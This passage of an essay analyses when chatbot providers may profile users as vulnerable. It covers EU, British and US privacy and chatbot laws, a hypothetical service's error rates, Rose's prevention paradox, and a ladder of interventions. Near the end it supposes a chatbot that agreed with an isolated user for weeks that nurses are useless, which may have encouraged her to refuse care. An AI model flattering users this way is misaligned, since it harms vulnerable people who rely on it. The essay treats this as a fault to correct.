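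The consent rule is probably the biggest obstacle for a chatbot provider, which can ask for consent in its next message. Asking might endanger someone whose abusive partner reads their chats, but it would rarely undermine an offer of help with a long illness.

Organisations can't use the new ground for significant decisions made by software alone. They may reuse data they collected for another purpose, but the same at-risk test applies, according to the ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition*.

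Some industries, such as gambling, have a specific duty to protect customers. The ICO says legal obligation is likely to be a more suitable lawful basis for companies whose regulators require them to treat at-risk customers fairly. For utility registers, the ICO has recognised a substantial public interest in giving vulnerable customers priority help during power cuts, according to Foot Anstey's *Changing the lawful basis for processing personal data to help vulnerable customers*. The utility still needs an Article 9 condition to process health data.

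The barristers' blog *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) points out that British courts don't have to follow the EU court's 2022 ruling on inferred data, because it came after Brexit. They may still take it into account. Under either system, a provider that deliberately recorded a user as chronically ill would struggle to argue that the record wasn't health data.

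### American health-data and chatbot laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers and insurers but not most consumer chatbots, so state laws matter more.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is one of the strictest state health privacy laws. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including anything an algorithm infers from other data. The act counts inferring health data as collecting it, so a company needs consent to do so unless the inference is necessary for a product or service the person requested. The company needs separate consent to share the data, unless sharing is necessary for that product or service.

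A user who asks whether two heart drugs interact has requested a service that involves health data. A weekly search of that user's account for signs of isolation is harder to describe as part of that request. A provider could argue that it needs the search to answer safely, but the wording of the law leaves this unclear.

Chatbot laws, by contrast, require companies to notice some people in trouble. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a Virginia legislative commission, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. New York requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the other states' proposals include crisis protocols, and many include reports to the authorities or special rules for children. None of the common provisions JCOTS lists requires companies to look for adults who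 are ill or homebound.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifiers or personal information. The software can respond to the message and add one to a counter, so the operator doesn't need to keep a list of suicidal users.

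The total will count referrals, not people, so it has the same limitation as the rates Sharma and colleagues reported for severe conversations. If the invented service reported 780,000 referrals in a year, they could come from 15,000 people referred every week or from 780,000 people referred once.

JCOTS also reports that critics of the California model say its long list of exemptions may leave out mainstream chatbots and that phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are vague. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, though the House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to give children crisis resources.

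US regulators are also demanding information about chatbot safety. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and other companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several states investigating the safety of OpenAI's users subpoenaed the company in June 2026. The subpoena doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law, and the company said it would respond constructively. The article adds that OpenAI has faced scrutiny over its use of health data. Companies may therefore have to show some regulators that they looked for harm while showing others that they limited how closely they monitored users.

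### Three actions at the invented service

The table applies these rules to three things the invented service might do after inferring that some users are homebound and chronically ill. The entries are interpretations, because none of the rulings above concerned a chatbot.

| Action | EU | Britain | Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the group's estimated size | Anonymous total is outside the GDPR; the screening needs a lawful basis and probably the statistics exception | Much the same | De-identified total is outside the health-data act; the screening may need consent |
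| Change defaults for inferred members | Explicit consent | Explicit consent, or safeguarding for people who meet its strict tests | Consent, unless necessary for the service requested |
| Contact a relative | Explicit consent in advance, or an emergency in which the user can't consent | The same, or safeguarding in some cases | Separate consent to share, unless necessary for the service requested |

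**Publishing an estimate** is the easiest to justify. The provider's case would be stronger if it screened a random sample of 1 million conversations instead of all 100 million, since the law limits processing to what is necessary. It would also have to keep the labels away from the teams that make decisions about accounts, and delete them after counting. Checking the classifier is harder to do without intruding on privacy, because staff who read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users are handling identifiable health data. Asking those users for permission would be legally safer, but the people who agreed might differ from those who refused.

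**Changing defaults** requires the provider to store or repeatedly infer a health label for each person. Double-checking the chatbot's answers about medicines for everyone on the list would be unlikely to count as a significant automated decision, because it would barely affect the 98,800 people listed by mistake. Refusing to answer their medical questions might well count, particularly for people who rely on the chatbot for medical answers. In either case, the provider would need an exception for using health data.

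The opt-in setting modelled on the Priority Services Register would avoid most of the difficulty, because the provider would record a need only with the user's explicit consent. The software would still have to process a mention of being housebound before suggesting the setting, but it would need to do that to answer the message anyway. The saved preference would also need protection from other uses. Christakis reports that OpenAI's advertising tests in the United States can draw on past chats and stored memories, so a preference saved as an ordinary memory could influence which advertisements a person sees.

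**Contacting a relative** is the hardest to justify. If the provider wrote to a man's sister because its software had inferred that he was ill and alone, it would be disclosing his health data when it could have asked him. The "vital interests" legal basis in the EU and Britain wouldn't cover this, because he faces no concrete emergency and can consent. The crisis duty in SB 243 wouldn't require it, because the law requires companies to refer the user to help, not to inform the family.

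The answer could change if he wrote that he had taken an overdose and then stopped replying, because the danger would be concrete and he might be unable to consent. Even then, the provider would have to explain why it contacted his sister instead of an ambulance service. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids much of this problem because the user chooses the contact in advance.

Contacting a relative of everyone on the invented service's list would also mean wrongly telling about 85% of those relatives that their family member was homebound and chronically ill. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate.

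## When profiling users to protect them is justified

Profiling users could be wrong even if every one of them explicitly consented. But a provider that obeyed every privacy law by never looking for vulnerable users could let them come to preventable harm.

### The duty to look

A company seems negligent if it could cheaply find out whom its product harms and chooses not to. The hypothetical service could run Clio on a week's sample for about $490, and 1,000 of its homebound, chronically ill users suffer serious harm.

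A California jury took a similar view of social media in March 2026, when it found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media and then depressed (Washington Examiner, *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction case*, 2026). Her suit accused the companies of failing to warn her of the risks, and the damages came to $6 million (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The verdict doesn't settle what chatbot providers owe their users, but a provider has to look for risks before it can warn users about them.

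The best reply is that a provider can have a duty to look for harm without having a duty to list the users at risk. If homebound users get wrong answers about drug interactions, the provider can learn what to fix from a count and a sample of the errors. The duty also depends on who causes the harm. In Halsband and Heinrichs's example, a bridge company has no duty to watch constantly for people about to jump, but the company doesn't cause them to jump. A chatbot provider has a stronger duty when its own software gives a wrong dose. When a user mentions that nobody has visited for a month, the provider's position is much like the bridge company's.

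Looking for high-risk users also exposes a company to criticism. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw a ballot initiative on children's safety. The coalition's letter cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. A company that had never counted these users would have given its critics less evidence to cite. To keep AI companies from benefiting by not knowing, there is a case for requiring them to look for high-risk users, as Britain requires gambling operators to do.

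### Where the information was supposed to go

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy means sharing information only as the norms of its original setting allow, not keeping it secret. Her theory, *contextual integrity*, describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Suppose a woman wants help with a letter to her insurer, so she tells a chatbot that she can't leave home. The chatbot can use that fact in the letter, but passing it to an advertising team would violate the terms on which she shared it. Adding her to a safety team's list also changes the recipient and the terms, so it needs a justification even if the team means well.

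People don't yet agree on the norms for chatbots. Duke University reports that many of the 21 people Emami-Naeini's team interviewed wrongly believed HIPAA protected their chatbot conversations as it would protect sessions with a therapist. A provider shouldn't take advantage of that mistake. But a therapist who saw a patient getting worse would remember it and raise it at the next session, so the norms of therapy would permit some protective use of what people say.

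Nissenbaum's theory also allows new flows of information that serve the purposes of the setting better than the old ones. The woman writes to the chatbot partly to manage her illness. A second check on its answers about medicines serves that purpose, but a message to her sister doesn't unless she has asked for one.

### Illness is not incapacity

Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. Disability-rights advocates have long objected to people treating illness as evidence that someone can't make decisions. A woman who has run her own dialysis for ten years may know more about it than anyone who reviews her account. If the chatbot stops discussing doses with her because software has labelled her vulnerable, she loses help that healthier users still get.

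This objection is strong against refusals, limits and calls to relatives, but weak against better answers, because correcting a false statement about a drug gives the woman more control over her treatment.

A related objection is harder to answer. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) argues that software which personalises health advice turns vulnerability into a set of personal attributes, even when the cause lies elsewhere. The software may adjust its message for someone in a deprived neighbourhood, but the neighbourhood doesn't change. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with testable predictions. Similarly, if a man's district nurse stops visiting, a chatbot provider might label him "isolated" and make the chatbot warmer, but this wouldn't restore the visits. A regional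 count of people in his position would at least give a health authority information it could act on.

### Harm to the group

*Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, is about people whom software sorts into groups they may not know exist. Floridi compares this to fishing with a net, which is meant to catch the shoal rather than any particular sardine. A right to see or delete one's own record gives little protection, because nobody needs that record to act against the group. If the invented service announced that 5% of its homebound users come to serious harm, an insurer could raise premiums for all 20,000 of them, including the 19,000 who come to no serious harm.

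Saying nothing would also hurt the group, because its members barely affect the service-wide average, so nobody would fix what harms them. The provider can limit the stigma by reporting faults in the chatbot, such as wrong answers about home dialysis, instead of traits of its users. It could also show its findings to disability organisations before publishing them. Those organisations can speak for disabled people, but hardly for the 98,800 others the software put in the group by mistake.

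### What people stop writing

People may say less when they know someone is watching. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes one of his own studies, in which some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language after learning that researchers were monitoring their social media use. The article gives no figures, and the study wasn't about chatbots. Many of the GPT-4o users surveyed by Duchesne and Xu had also begun to avoid personal topics, but these users came largely from a campaign. The effect is probably real, but its size among ordinary chatbot users is unknown.

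Self-censorship would also make the monitoring less accurate. The invented service's list included 17,400 homebound users, assuming that 5% of their conversations mention it. If fear of monitoring halved that rate, the list would include about 12,700 homebound users but still have the same 98,800 people listed by mistake. The share of listed people who are homebound would fall from 15% to 11%. People who withheld information would get worse answers, because a chatbot can't warn someone that a drug could damage their kidneys further if they don't mention their kidney disease.

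A defender of monitoring can reply that people accept it when they see that it helps them, as most people on the New Orleans list seemed to. Keeping the monitoring secret is a poor alternative, because it prevents self-censorship only until a journalist reports it.

People also have reason to fear that a company might use the results for other purposes. A list of lonely, heavy users identifies people who may be easy to keep online and reluctant to leave. Providers already hold the conversations and could compile such a list at any time, but doing so adds risk because finished labels are much easier to misuse, even by accident, than a hundred million conversations. A written rule against commercial use helps, and deleting the labels after each analysis protects people even if the company later changes its rules.

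### Users who campaign against classifiers

Some users have organised against software that reacts to their emotions. *Allow adults to be vulnerable*, a petition from December 2025, speaks for adults with anxiety, trauma or neurodiversity who rely on AI as "a quiet form of support". It asks for freedom from automatic filters, consent to system changes and protection of vulnerable users, but attracted almost no signatures. A larger petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, objected that OpenAI was moving emotional conversations to a more restricted model, even for paying adults. Its organiser claimed more than 3,000 supporters by mid-October and reported that Altman had promised looser filters (Draganov (2025), in *Petition Update #2*).

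For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among posts clear enough to classify, about 8% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes in the model's behavior. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% appealed to trust or a continuing relationship and 29% to users' rights or fair treatment. A second study of the movement, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found that taking away people's choice turned their complaints into a protest about autonomy and fair procedure. Neither study can show what users outside the campaign think.

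The most direct attack on classifiers comes from a campaign website, *Americans against behavioral surveillance at scale without psychosocial validation* (2026). The campaign objects that classifiers treat "the user as the risk variable", that nobody has shown their categories match real psychological states, and that people they flag get worse service without notice or appeal. It doesn't oppose safety systems in general. It urges users to complain to their state's attorney general and supplies the text of the complaint.

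Its complaint about error rates is largely fair. OpenAI published no false positive rate with its estimates of distress, and Sharma and colleagues' comparison with one human rater can't provide one for ordinary conversations. The charge of secrecy is only partly right. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it might move sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had chosen, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed later that month that this could happen in the middle of a chat, as Wu records. But a person can't tell from a general announcement why a particular reply has changed.

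Other claims don't hold up:

- The campaign traces the classifiers on major platforms to the study by Phang and colleagues, but gives no evidence that any company built its live systems from that research. The template in the *Complaint toolkit* also lists "reality distortion" as a category that companies monitor. Sharma and colleagues used a scale of that kind to study past conversations, which doesn't show that Anthropic applies it to live ones.
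- It says that the same study never examined the platform's own design. In fact, six of the twenty narrower classifiers look only at the chatbot's messages and two look at exchanges between user and chatbot, and the accompanying trial randomised which version of the chatbot people used.
- It cites a peer-reviewed critique of the classifiers. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, criticise the trial's findings of harm and don't discuss the classifiers. They point out that participants used the chatbot for only 5.32 minutes a day on average, and suggest that people already in distress chose to use it more. That explanation puts the difference in the users, where the campaign says it doesn't belong.
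- It says that the jury in March found fault with Meta's and YouTube's recommendation systems. The reported finding covers the design or operation of the platforms, and the case wasn't about classifiers that look for distress.

These errors weaken the legal complaint. The demands for published error rates, notice and appeal don't depend on them.

### Rose's argument about prevention

In 1985, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two ways to prevent disease. A *high-risk strategy* finds the people most likely to fall ill and protects them, while a *population strategy* lowers the risk a little for everyone. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk but only 13% of the affected births. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but about half the affected births, because there were so many of them. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives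 alcohol as another example, since moderate drinkers account for more of the total disease than heavy drinkers.

The invented service has the same pattern. Its homebound, chronically ill users have 50 times the risk of everyone else, but they make up only about 9% of the people who come to serious harm (1,000 of 10,980). The table compares a modest improvement for everyone with much stronger help for a list of users. The last row uses the list of 17,400 homebound users and 98,800 others, and assumes that each person on it has the average risk of their actual group.

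| Measure | People reached | Cases of serious harm prevented | People reached per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer default that cuts everyone's risk by 10% | 10,000,000 | 1,098 | about 9,100 |
| Help that halves the risk, with a perfect list | 20,000 | 500 | 40 |
| The same help, with the realistic list | 116,200 | about 484 | about 240 |

The safer default prevents more harm than a perfect list and a perfect remedy, which together could prevent at most 1,000 cases. The safer default would have to cut everyone's risk by only 4.4% to match the last row. It also doesn't require giving anyone a health label. Nobody knows whether a real provider could achieve such a cut, because nobody has measured how much serious harm a chatbot's ordinary mistakes cause.

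Rose observed that population strategies struggle to win support because they do a lot of good overall but very little for each person. A chatbot provider has the same difficulty, because it can point to an alert that reached a relative in time but can't identify the people a better default saved. Dockweiler and colleagues describe how money and political attention tend to go to measures with visible effects on individuals.

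### When targeting still wins

The calculation changes if the protective measure can do harm. Suppose it seriously hurts one in every 5,000 people who receive it. Giving it to everyone would hurt 2,000 people and protect 1,098, while giving it only to people on the realistic list would hurt about 23 and protect 484. Rose cited as a warning a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved in a large trial. He thought it safer to remove something harmful from everyone's life than to add something new. By that reasoning, a provider can correct false medical answers for all its users fairly freely, but should test a daily wellbeing check-in on a small group first.

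Staff time matters in the same way. A ten-minute phone call from a nurse to every user would take about 1.7 million hours, compared with 19,400 hours to call only the users on the list.

Targeting also works better when harm is more concentrated, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* explains for disease. At the invented service's rates, the homebound group would need about 196,000 people, almost ten times its actual size, to account for half of all serious harm.

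A default may also fail the people who need it most. Dockweiler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that population-wide measures can widen health gaps, because people with more resources benefit more from them. For example, advice to ask a pharmacist helps most users, but not those who can't get to a pharmacy. And if a default cut everyone's risk by 10%, homebound users would still be 50 times as likely as others to come to harm. One can reasonably think a provider owes them extra help, even if the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.

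A provider can, however, target protection without labelling people. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that the patients at highest risk aren't always the ones treatment helps. A provider could similarly choose conversations where extra help would be useful, for example by running an extra check whenever a question involves two medicines. This would protect the homebound man who asks calmly about his heart drugs, and the daughter who asks on her father's behalf, without any record of who is ill.

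### A ladder of responses

The seven responses below are ordered from least to most intrusive. The evidence and consent requirements in the last two columns are proposals that follow from the arguments above, and the law may require more.

| Response | Example | Evidence needed | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the model for everyone | Correct its answers about drug interactions | Tests that show fewer errors and no serious new ones | None from individuals, but advance notice of large changes |
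| 2. Offer tools to everyone | A search for phone appointments | Signs that people find it useful | Choosing to use it |
| 3. Opt-in settings | A user asks for extra checks on medical answers | Her own statement | Explicit, and easy to withdraw |
| 4. Help within a conversation | Suggest a home visit to someone who says she can't go out | What she has just written | None in advance, and she can decline |
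| 5. Treat inferred members differently | Label an account and change how the chatbot answers it | Known error rates, and a trial that includes people labelled by mistake | Explicit consent to the label |
| 6. Human review | A trained employee reads flagged messages | Signs of serious danger, beyond membership of a group | Agreement in advance, except in an emergency |
| 7. Contact a third party | Alert a relative or an ambulance service | A reviewer's judgement that the danger is concrete and that contact is likely to help | A contact chosen in advance, except in an emergency when the person can't respond |

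Threats to other people are an exception to the last row, since a would-be attacker's refusal can't decide the matter.

Even the first step, changing the product for everyone, can hurt some users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for everyone, some of the loudest protests came from the people who had relied on it most. Large changes therefore need advance notice.

The biggest jump is from step 4 to step 5, where the provider starts keeping judgements about people that they did not supply themselves. From step 5 on, the evidence has to be much better. Fewer than 1 in 100 people on the realistic list would come to serious harm, so even if a response always worked, preventing one case would mean intervening with about 120 people. That may be acceptable when the response is a second check on medical answers, which most people would never notice, but it would be very hard to defend when the response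 is a phone call to relatives.

Accurately identifying people at risk isn't enough to justify profiling them, because the outreach that follows may not help. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) tested whether outreach prevents self-harm among 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Researchers randomly offered them care management, online training in coping skills, or only their usual care. Over 18 months, 3.3% of those offered care management harmed themselves, which was no better than usual care. Among those offered the training, 3.9% did, which was significantly worse than usual care, as the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) also reports. That difference was no longer significant under a broader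 definition of self-harm, so the training may not be dangerous. Neither programme reduced self-harm, even though the patients had reported their own thoughts, the programmes drew on effective treatments, and health services ran them. A chatbot company that acts on inferences about its users has less reason to assume that its outreach helps.

### An isolated user who refuses help

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with severe lung disease lives alone and writes to the invented service every day. Over six weeks she mentions that she has cancelled her nurse's visits, eats once a day and sleeps in her chair. The chatbot suggests a phone appointment. She says no and asks it not to bring up the subject again. Her messages make sense, and she says nothing about wanting to die.

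A rule of *necessity* requires the provider to try gentler steps first. The provider has tried them without success, but that justifies human review only if the review would work. A human reviewer would read what the chatbot has already read, and could probably offer her only the same appointment.

A strict ban on stored labels would serve her badly, because nobody could see her decline from a single conversation. A better rule would allow short-lived notes like OpenAI's safety summaries, but limit them to what she said, because "eats once a day" is much easier for her to correct than "vulnerable". It would also let her read and delete the notes.

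*Notice* means that the chatbot tells the user it has seen a change. She might answer that a new medicine has taken away her appetite, which her doctor would want to know, or she might stop mentioning food. The provider has to accept that risk, because keeping quiet works only until she finds out. A right of *appeal* helps if she can use it before the provider changes her service, but it is useless if a stranger has already phoned her sister.

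*Purpose limits* forbid the provider from using her decline to sell her anything. They should also stop the product from making her decline worse, for example by prompting her to keep chatting. *Outside auditors* can't help her tonight, but they could examine many cases like hers to find out how often the chatbot encouraged the refusal.

That possibility matters because the chatbot may have influenced her refusal. If it has agreed for weeks that nurses are useless, the product is faulty and the provider should correct it, as OpenAI could have done for Allan Brooks.

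If the chatbot has behaved well and she still refuses help, the provider shouldn't contact her sister. No evidence shows that contacting relatives helps people in her position, so a requirement of *measured benefit* counts against it. The chatbot should keep answering her questions, tell her plainly which symptoms need urgent treatment, and raise the subject of getting help again only when something changes. She may die because she refused help, and anyone who defends these limits has to accept that. Without them, a company could overrule sick adults whenever its software flagged them as getting worse.

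The answer changes if she writes that she can't breathe and her next messages make no sense. She is then in immediate danger and may be unable to decide for herself, so the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance and a reviewer should try to send one. The provider's logs give only a rough location, so the ambulance might not find her unless she had already agreed to let the provider store her address.
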